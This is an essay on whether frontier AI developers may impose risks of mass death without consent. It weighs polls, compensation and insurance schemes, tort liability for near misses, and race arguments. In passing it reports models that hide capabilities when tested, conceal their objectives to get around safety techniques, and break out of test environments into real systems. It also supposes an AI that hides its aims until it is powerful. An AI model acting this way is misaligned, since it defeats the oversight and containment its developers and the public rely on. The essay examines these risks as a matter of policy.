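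Douglas and colleagues do not discuss mass death, and their distinction between passengers and pedestrians does not apply to it. A chatbot subscriber is like a passenger when the danger is bad advice, since cancelling the subscription removes most of that danger. Cancelling does not protect the subscriber from a model that kills everyone, so the subscriber is then in the same position as a pedestrian. The developer's staff are in danger too, but unlike everyone else, some of them can decide to stop developing the model.

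According to Douglas and colleagues, both laws and the developer's own responsibilities can keep dependence from becoming domination. The developer must reduce the risk beforehand, and explain itself and accept blame afterwards. The later duties can't work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to ask for an explanation. The duty to reduce the risk prevents domination only if somebody can enforce it, because a master may also feel a strong obligation to be kind and still dominate. For mass death, then, outside control has to operate before the system is built or released.

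### What the public has said

Some people have tried to make public support a condition for developing superintelligence. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its early supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute has since collected more than 71,000 signatures.

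The second condition is unusual because it would keep superintelligence off limits even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement does not define "strong" or specify whose support counts or how to measure it.

The institute published an American poll alongside the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not been asking humanity for permission, and added, "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable." But the institute polled only Americans, and people in other countries may have different views.

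Polls from 2026 also covered only Americans. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* comes from a campaign, so its figure needs more caution. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether it is moral to create AI at all.

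| Poll | Question or statement (shortened) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | AI is advancing… | Too quickly 63%, at about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
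| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Agree 69%, disagree 9% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits | Disagree 49.5% |

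The polls all show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter control, but not that most want it to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Support for much the same ban fell from 63% to 21% between the two questions, when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Whoever writes the options can therefore strongly influence the answer. This is a problem for any attempt to get public consent by asking people to accept or reject a finished plan. If the only choices are a dangerous AI system and no AI at all, people cannot ask for the safer medical AI that Lena and Omar would both prefer.

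### Why a poll is not consent

A poll measures what people think, whereas to consent is to give someone permission. A hospital can't operate on a patient just because 82% of similar patients favour surgery. The 1,007 people in the AI Policy Institute's sample answered for themselves, and nobody had authorised them to accept a risk on anyone else's behalf.

Their answers also would not meet the standard for informed consent. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. None of the questions in the table asks whether the respondent would accept a stated probability of mass death. People who say AI is moving "too fast" may be thinking of their jobs.

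Still, polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. Someone who needs permission has to obtain it, and silence or indifference is not enough. A developer that claimed to have the public's permission would have trouble explaining why 82% of voters say that companies should first demonstrate control. If the figures were reversed, the developer could reasonably call its work popular, but the people who disagreed would not have consented.

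### Technologies that spread without a vote

Defenders of AI developers can reply that no important technology has ever met these standards. Nobody held a referendum on electricity, cars or the internet, and most people are glad to have them. Green says society has treated technology as "innocent until proven guilty", and quotes the Silicon Valley saying that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission. He believes this approach no longer suits AI, but that approach has a good record. If inventors had needed everyone's agreement in advance, the world would probably be much poorer and many people would have died younger.

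The reply succeeds against the demand for unanimous consent, and it is a good defence of ordinary AI products, whose faults companies and regulators can discover and correct. But although nobody voted on earlier technologies at the start, the public later gained some control over them by judging their effects and changing the rules. Governments introduced driving licences and seat-belt laws after cars had killed many people, and they banned leaded petrol after decades of use.

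The important difference between AI and these cases is that mass death might leave nobody able to change the rules, whereas people can still change them after a car accident. Asking for forgiveness afterwards makes sense only if enough people survive to refuse it. Irreversibility alone does not set AI apart, because a car accident is irreversible for the pedestrian it kills, and burning coal has changed the climate for centuries to come.

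Nuclear weapons are a harder precedent, because they could also cause mass death and the governments that built them did not ask the world's permission. Humanity has survived them so far, but that does not show that the risk was justified, and many people consider the nuclear arms race a warning rather than a model. Those governments could at least claim to act for their own citizens, with an authority that a private company does not have.

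Omar will die if the cure comes late, and he never agreed to that. This is a strong reason to count his interests, and a defender of AI might cite it to show that delay is irreversible too, but delaying AI still differs from developing it. A developer that holds back voluntarily needs nobody's permission, because Omar's need for a cure does not entitle it to gamble with Lena's life. A government that forces developers to stop needs democratic authority, because it is exercising power over them and over patients like Omar.

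## Whether compensation can make the risk acceptable

A developer that cannot get Lena's permission might offer her money instead. People accept this in smaller matters. A builder whose crane damages a neighbour's roof can usually make up for it by paying for a new one, even though the neighbour never agreed to the crane. If payment could also make the risk from frontier AI acceptable, a developer would need a great deal of money, but it would not need the consent of all eight billion people.

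### Nozick on paying for risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick considered allowing some risky acts on condition that whoever does them fully compensates anyone harmed. He wanted to avoid the paralysis that a right against every risk would cause. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

Nozick thought the fear that some acts cause was a reason to forbid them altogether, even if the victims would be compensated. If anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fee, people would live in fear of it even if they knew they would get the money. An attacker who paid his victim would pay nothing to the many other people he had frightened.

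Nozick also worried that compensation would be too low. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, explains that full compensation is the smallest sum that leaves a person indifferent, whereas people who bargain usually get more. Suppose Lena would accept a certain risk for $1,000 and the developer would pay up to $50,000 to impose it. If they negotiated, they would settle somewhere in between. If the developer instead imposes the risk without asking and then sends her $1,000, it keeps the whole gain.

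Both reasons count against frontier developers. Many people would fear mass death whatever anyone promised to pay, and nobody has bargained with Lena.

Nozick's main principle of compensation protects people who want to take risks. If the public forbids someone to do something that might harm others, it must compensate that person for any disadvantage the ban causes. A ban on dangerous training runs might then oblige the public to pay the developer. Nozick made an exception for Russian roulette. As Handfield reads him, the public owes nothing to a person who threatens to play it on a stranger just to get paid for stopping. Even someone who sincerely enjoys the game suffers no real disadvantage from a ban, though Nozick admitted that he had no theory of what a disadvantage is.

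A frontier developer is harder to classify, because its products are useful and it wants to build them rather than be paid not to. Its claim to compensation would be weak if it could still make money from safer systems. Omar, who would lose a possible cure, would have a stronger claim.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

A developer could pay everyone for bearing the risk, or wait and pay only the people it harms. Endörfer shows how much this choice matters with an example in which ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses his left arm to falling debris.

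Suppose about ten of the ten million residents will be hurt, and $500,000 would fully make up for each injury. Under one scheme, only the injured are paid, and they get $500,000 each. Under the other, every resident gets 50 cents, and the injured get nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million.

Ex ante contractualists, who judge a rule by people's prospects beforehand, seem unable to prefer the first scheme. To someone who cares only about the average payout, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so the second scheme would be the better deal if it paid a dollar. On this view, once Jeb has had his dollar, nobody owes him anything for his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. Ex post contractualists avoid it because they start from the complaint of a man who has lost an arm, and a dollar does almost nothing to answer that complaint.

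One reply Endörfer considers is that people should help Jeb simply because he is badly hurt. But if this duty covers only bandages and a trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers $500,000 worth of help, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They would then no longer have to oppose air travel, and the main reason for preferring ex ante contractualism would disappear. Another reply is that residents would be afraid of ending up injured and unpaid. Endörfer thinks a one-in-a-million chance causes little fear, and that a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for it. Society could also pay both sums, but people who care only about averages would be just as happy with a dollar now and nothing later.

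A better reply is that most people are risk-averse and would choose insurance against losing an arm over receiving a dollar. Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough sum, perhaps $10,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, but he points out that contractualists can object only to the burden on each person who pays, not to the total, and that burden may be small.

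This answer leaves out another way to spend the $100 billion. If each resident took 50 cents less, there would be enough to give every injured person an extra $500,000. A risk-averse resident would prefer $9,999.50 with this insurance to $10,000 without it, and the same is true for any other budget. So ex ante contractualists can explain why Jeb should get his $500,000, as long as money is at least as useful to him after the injury as before. That is a reasonable assumption if he loses an arm, but it is false if he dies.

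Yunmeng Cai, who also judges risks ex ante, defends a principle that would protect Jeb. Under it, anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee its victims enough compensation that, in words Endörfer quotes, "the harm they suffer is reasonably reduced". People can reject a risk if a less risky arrangement would bring similar benefits, and compensation can make an arrangement less risky by reducing the harm when precautions fail. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022), Cai adds that many common risks are by-products of the institutions a society chooses, although theories of social insurance tend to treat them as given. On this view, society owes Jeb compensation because it put him in danger by choosing to allow air travel.

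Cai's principle suits air travel, but a frontier AI developer could not keep the guarantee. Although it can promise to pay people who lose their jobs or have their bank accounts hacked, it can't promise to soften the harm to people it kills.

### Losses that money cannot repair

Endörfer accepts that compensation cannot make every risk acceptable. He imagines a rule that lets people aim a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at someone's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any wound. Even full compensation would not make this acceptable, because it is an intolerable way to treat people. Compensation also cannot justify a risk if it would cost the payers too much, or if no sum could make up for the harm, as with death. If an activity is almost certain to kill someone, Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists should usually forbid it, unless forbidding it would cause more harms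 of similar weight.

Ambulances meet this exception. They may run red lights because doing so saves more people than it kills. If it didn't, the rule allowing it would be a bad one, however generously the ambulance service paid the bereaved. A developer can try to defend a risk of mass death in the same way, by arguing that its systems will prevent more deaths than they are expected to cause. But that defense depends on the lives saved, and an offer of compensation adds nothing to it.

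After an ordinary fatal accident, a court can order the company responsible to pay the victim's family, which helps the survivors though not the victim. Mass death would probably kill many of the heirs too, and there might be no court to hear the case. The company also could not afford to pay. American agencies assume a value of roughly $10 million per life when they decide how much to spend on preventing a death. At that rate, a billion deaths would come to $10 quadrillion, about eighty times what the world produces in a year.

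In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018), the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes a constraint that does not depend on payment. She wants a principle that prevents the kind of large-scale risks that have led to catastrophe without stopping desirable progress. In one version, it is wrong to risk a harm that nobody could repair even in principle, because something irreplaceable would be lost. In another, it is wrong to risk more damage than people could realistically repair.

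The first version does not ban driving, because a fatal car crash, though a terrible loss, does not remove any kind of thing from the world. Human extinction is the clearest example of what this version bans. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave the species alive, but the survivors might be unable to rebuild, so the second version could apply.

But taken literally, the first version forbids any risk of extinction, however small. Even crossing a street would then be wrong, as Häggström's example showed. The principle should therefore apply only above some minimum probability, which we can't derive from reparability alone. Reparability is still a good reason not to treat mass death like Jeb's arm, where a promise to pay can make a risk easier to accept.

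In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm argues that money can repair a moral wrong if it also expresses regret and apology. This makes advance payment look worse, because a developer that pays everyone and then starts the dangerous run anyway is not really apologising for it.

### What insurers can cover

A company that can't afford to pay its victims would normally buy insurance. In October 2026 Anthropic published the documents for its first sale of shares to the public. Companies list many risks in such documents because investors have to know what could go wrong, and listing a risk doesn't imply that it is likely. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and even of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".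 *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also said its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement is much smaller than the losses from mass death would be, since at $10 million per life it would compensate for 150 deaths.

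The warning about insurance is meant for shareholders, who could lose their money, but it also means that victims could go unpaid. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic does say on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It has this duty because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the bus driver in Nairobi has no claim under it.

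Insurance also works badly for correlated risks, because if every house burns on the same night, there are no luckier owners whose premiums can cover the losses. A policy that pays out only if everyone dies would cost an insurer nothing to sell, since nobody could claim on it. The premium would therefore give a developer no reason to make extinction less likely.

Insurers could not fully cover the American nuclear industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) discusses the government's response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Each reactor operator buys its own insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The two layers now total roughly $16 billion. Victims can get money quickly, and every operator has a reason to care about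 safety at other companies' plants.

Kierans and colleagues point out that the harm can exceed the cap on what the industry pays. At $10 million per life, $16 billion would cover 1,600 deaths, and compensation for any further deaths would depend on Congress. They still see the Act as a useful model for AI, because a cap could reward developers that submit to strict safety certification. They also like the rule that nuclear operators must pay for harm done by outsiders if poor security made it possible.

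For ordinary AI accidents, this would be an improvement, especially since the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. But a cap also works as a subsidy. A company that pays the same for 2,000 deaths as for two billion has no greater financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. For frontier AI, the largest disasters may account for most of the expected deaths.

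### Charging for near misses

Tort liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, often depends on negligence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Under this rule, a developer that skips a cheap safeguard may have to pay even if its competitors skip it too. But if it takes every reasonable precaution, it pays nothing for the danger that remains.

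The law professor Gabriel Weil would charge developers for that remaining danger before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that they should have to carry insurance and pay for harm from dangerous systems even if they were careful. His most distinctive proposal is to award punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Courts normally reserve these damages for malice or recklessness.

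Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is

0.000001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 million.

If the catastrophe happened, the developer would owe $10 trillion and could not pay. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a near miss, in which the system escapes control and does some damage before engineers shut it down. A court could charge the developer $1 billion for the near miss, which is the $10 million expected loss it imposes on others divided by 0.01. Before the launch, the developer's expected payment would therefore be $10 million, equal to that expected loss. If a $5 million safeguard would remove the danger, buying it before the launch would save the company money.

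This is a clever way around the problem of dead victims, because living people can collect the money from a company that still exists. It also gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own systems, which is often more than a regulator knows. But it deters more than it compensates. The people hurt in the near miss would receive far more than they lost, while everyone else who was in danger would get nothing. Even if the state divided the $1 billion among eight billion people, each would get only 12.5 cents.

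Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If one expert witness put it at 0.1% and another at 10%, the damages would differ by a factor of a hundred. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual loss, so an appeals court might not uphold a $1 billion award for an incident that did $10 million of damage.

The larger difficulty is that the right charge soon exceeds what a company can pay. The table shows the same calculation for a system that might kill all eight billion people, again with a 1% chance of a near miss.

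| Chance of killing everyone | Expected loss per person | Total expected loss | Charge for a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | $80 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $800 trillion | $80 quadrillion |

A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so a 1% chance of a near miss exposes it to an expected loss of at most $10 billion. That is an eighth of the harm it imposes in the middle row. The charge would fully cover a risk of extinction only up to about one in eight million, far below all the published estimates. Compulsory insurance would raise this limit, but only by as much as insurers could pay.

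### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil's proposal works only if a near miss comes before the catastrophe. Some catastrophes would probably have one. For example, terrorists who use an AI model to design a weapon may fail several times before they succeed, and each attempt could lead to a lawsuit. But an AI system that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to achieve them might cause no small accidents first. If the chance of a near miss in Weil's scheme were one in a million instead of 1%, the charge in the first example would be $10 trillion, which is as impossible to collect as damages for the catastrophe itself. If there were no chance of a near miss, the developer would never pay anything.

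This is a realistic worry. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

The charge could even reward the wrong kind of safety work. Suppose courts fix it at $1 billion per near miss. A developer with a 1% chance of a near miss then expects to pay $10 million, and halving that chance saves it $5 million, even if a catastrophe is no less likely. It could do so by training away small, visible failures without fixing the cause of the large ones. It could also lower its bill by hiding incidents. The proposal therefore works best where the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents.

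Better containment is one such precaution. In the Hugging Face hack, both the victim and the failure to contain OpenAI's agents were identifiable, so the kind of lawsuit Weil wants would at least have been possible. A jury would still have had to decide how close the incident came to something much worse, and LeCun would presumably have testified that it had not come close at all.

Tort law also generally requires that someone has been harmed, unlike criminal laws against endangering people. If engineers catch an escaping model before it damages anything, nobody can sue successfully. The same is true of the secret training run. Charging for near misses is probably worth trying because it would make some dangerous projects less profitable, but it can't make a risk acceptable if the developer expects no warning.

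### Sharing the profits

If everyone might die, the only payment certain to reach people is one they receive beforehand. Compensating people for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in all, which a very profitable industry might be able to pay. For a 1% risk, it would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in all, which is more than six times the world's yearly output.

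The developer could spend less by paying each person only the minimum they would accept. Poor people would often accept less, because they need the money more. The bus driver in Nairobi might settle for $2,000 while Lena would insist on $100,000, and both would be fully compensated by Nozick's definition. But this would make it cheapest to endanger the people with the least money, which is a good reason to pay everyone the same.

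Several proposals would share the profits from AI more widely. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of world output. Governments could also tax AI companies, or hold shares in them and pay the dividends to citizens. Faccenda's *Individual expectations and climate risk* (2025) describes a similar idea in climate ethics, the Beneficiary Pays Principle, under which people who have gained by imposing a risk should compensate its victims.

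Unlike insurance, profit sharing pays people if AI goes well and gives them nothing if it kills them. It can still improve their prospects, as a lottery ticket does, but the sums are small. If a developer made $1 trillion a year and divided half of it equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get $62.50 a year. Over 60 years that comes to $3,750, a small fraction of the $100,000 price of a 1% risk of death when a life is valued at $10 million. A national fund could pay its own citizens more, but an American fund would pay the bus driver nothing.

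Sharing the profits would help to answer Lena's complaint about fairness, but it does much less for people who would have refused the risk. Full compensation is supposed to leave people no worse off by their own standards, and for some who would refuse, no sum would do that, because they do not think their children's lives are for sale. Lena could return her $62.50, but that would not reduce the danger she is in.

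Governments sometimes override a refusal and pay for it, and a defender of profit sharing could cite this as a precedent. The state can buy a house against the owner's will to make way for a railway, and many people accept this if the price is fair. But a public authority decides that the railway is worth building, and the owner can challenge the decision and the price in court and use the money to buy another house. A frontier developer that pays dividends has made the decision itself and set its own price, and its payments can't replace what people would lose.

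## What developers owe the people they expose

A developer that proceeds without consent or adequate compensation needs another justification, most plausibly that the benefits are large enough and that there is no safer way to get them. It can honestly say this only if it has looked for safer ways, tested its systems and let outsiders examine the results, so it has a duty to do all three.

### Six duties

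A developer should take precautions in proportion to what could go wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how companies train, test and guard their models. If he is right, a company that leaves out a useful precaution is responsible for the extra risk. At $10 million per life, lowering the chance of everyone's death by one in 80 million is worth $1 billion. But there must be some evidence that a precaution works, or the duty would have no limit.

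The developer should also choose the less risky of two routes to the same benefit, such as the narrower medical AI that Lena and Omar would both prefer. The duty includes looking for such alternatives, since a company could otherwise avoid it by not looking. Sometimes the safer route is a slower one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) estimates that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Amodei knows that delay can do harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if his estimate is right, it is a strong reason to slow down.

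People can't contest or vote on a danger they don't know about, and the developer usually knows the most about its own systems. The developer therefore has a duty to disclose what it knows, including results that make it look bad. Evan Hubinger did this when he wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The Next Web reported. The duty has exceptions, such as details that would help someone build a weapon.

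Anthropic publishes risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Developers should therefore accept outside checks. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who have roughly the access of an employee and can report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. The evaluators had started by November, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. The public would have more control if the law required developers to host evaluators, as Amodei now proposes.

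Häggström's demand that developers show the risk to be small also needs an argument. One argument is that developers choose to create the risk and have the best access to the evidence. If the public had to prove the danger instead, a company could protect itself by not investigating it.

Häggström thinks current safety tests can't meet this burden. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face after release. A model that can tell when it is being tested may hide what it can do, so testers have to trust the system they are checking. They also have to run the model before they know that running it is safe. The last two problems have already appeared in practice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That summer, according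 to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

A burden of proof that no test can meet amounts to a ban, which would be a serious loss for patients like Omar. The standard should therefore depend on what a system could plausibly do. Ordinary medical testing is enough for a program that only reads X-rays, but a system that might escape human control needs much stronger evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to agree that the industry lacks such evidence. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

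Finally, a developer should set limits in advance and stop when it reaches them. Otherwise it will decide whether to stop after it has spent billions of dollars and while rivals are close behind, when its judgement is least reliable. A developer may still abandon a written limit. According to The Next Web, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if it says in advance what evidence would change its mind.

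### What remains if the risk is small

If a sceptic puts the chance of AI killing everyone at one in ten million, that is still 800 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, this would justify spending up to $8 billion on precautions. Someone who puts the chance at zero doesn't have this reason to spend money on precautions, but frontier AI can also do great damage without killing everyone.

Franzen, who worries about misuse rather than extinction, still sees "tremendous value" in cooperation on AI security. The economist Dean Baker also sets extinction aside. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), he imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls, or falsifies a clinical trial so that a dangerous drug gets approved. These dangers are enough to support duties of precaution, disclosure and outside checking, much like those of a drug company. Disclosure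 should also appeal to sceptics, because if they are right, the evidence will help their case.

The more demanding duties depend on the risk being large. Someone who doubts this has little reason to accept long delays for the whole industry, or a standard of proof so high that no new model can meet it. Limits set in advance would still make sense, but they could apply to particular uses, such as help with hacking, and a company could usually improve its safeguards instead of stopping.

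### If we stop, someone worse will get there first

Frontier developers' main defence is that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will build the technology first. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, could no longer accept this reasoning. According to The Next Web, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Hubinger said Coxon was right about the danger, but stayed.

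People who use this defence may mean that nothing would change if they stopped, that AI is safer overall because they take part, or that they can influence the rules only if they are among the leading developers. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that stopping changes nothing holds only if rivals would build much the same system almost as soon. Fudan University summarises a report in which Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Amodei gives this some support in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), where he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But rivals don't always use a pause to get ahead. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face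 hack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's November essay announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives median estimates of the delay's effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates are very uncertain, and the group thinks the first one is slightly too low.

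| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months |

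Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so the estimate in the first row doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped entirely. The estimate therefore can't settle whether one company's restraint achieves almost nothing, though it seems to support that claim. Even a few days could matter when so many lives are at risk. In one of Bostrom's examples, a year of safety research lowers a 20% risk of extinction by two percentage points. At that rate, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.014 percentage points, or 1.1 million expected deaths, though deaths among people waiting for cures would offset part of the gain. Amodei says the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the files that make up a trained model). The delay could therefore be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

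Even if stopping would change nothing, that does not fully excuse a developer for continuing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Four companies that each say a rival would have built the same system are in a similar position. Each may be right that its own choice makes no difference, but together they create the danger.

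### Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk

Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk below what it would be if the company didn't exist. He calls his method a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. If this works, the company's participation in AI development saves lives in expectation.

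Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with numbers. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The risk of catastrophe is then 20% or 40%, depending on who develops it first, and Dearnaley concludes that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

But staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, the total risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%, compared with 40% if it left. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and that adds 12 points to the risk whoever wins, the total becomes 42%, and leaving would have been safer. The break-even point is 10 extra points, or 5 if Anthropic has a 25% chance of winning. So a company that makes this argument needs evidence that it is more careful than its rivals and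 evidence of how much it speeds them up.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are far from adequate. Neither of them measures how much Anthropic improves safety practices or how much it accelerates the field, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

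Every company can also claim to be the careful one. As Häggström recounts, DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. If all four companies now think they are the safest, at least three are wrong. The argument has sped up the race, because each new company founded to make AI safer became another competitor.

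The people who make the argument profit from it. That is a reason to want evidence from people who don't, though it doesn't make the argument false. Coxon has more credibility because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he told Axios he still owned equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

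Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument about authoritarian governments. It warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and says the United States must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. This is a good reason to care who controls AI, but a much weaker reason to accept a risk of losing control of it, since an uncontrollable American system would kill people just as surely as a Chinese one. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

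### Influence from the front

Governments do listen to leading companies. After Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps across the industry. But that doesn't mean a company has to lead to have influence. Amodei himself says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Coxon no longer had a company when his resignation post drew more than 115 million views.

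In July 2026, employees at the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) mentions an obvious complaint, that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself.

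The companies can reply that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. A company in this position can race and still, without contradiction, ask for rules that bind everyone, much as someone can pay only the taxes they owe while campaigning for higher ones. But it should then lobby hard for those rules and promise to slow down if its rivals do. If it fights regulation instead, its claim to be trapped is hard to believe. Companies also don't have to wait for Congress. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that American states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

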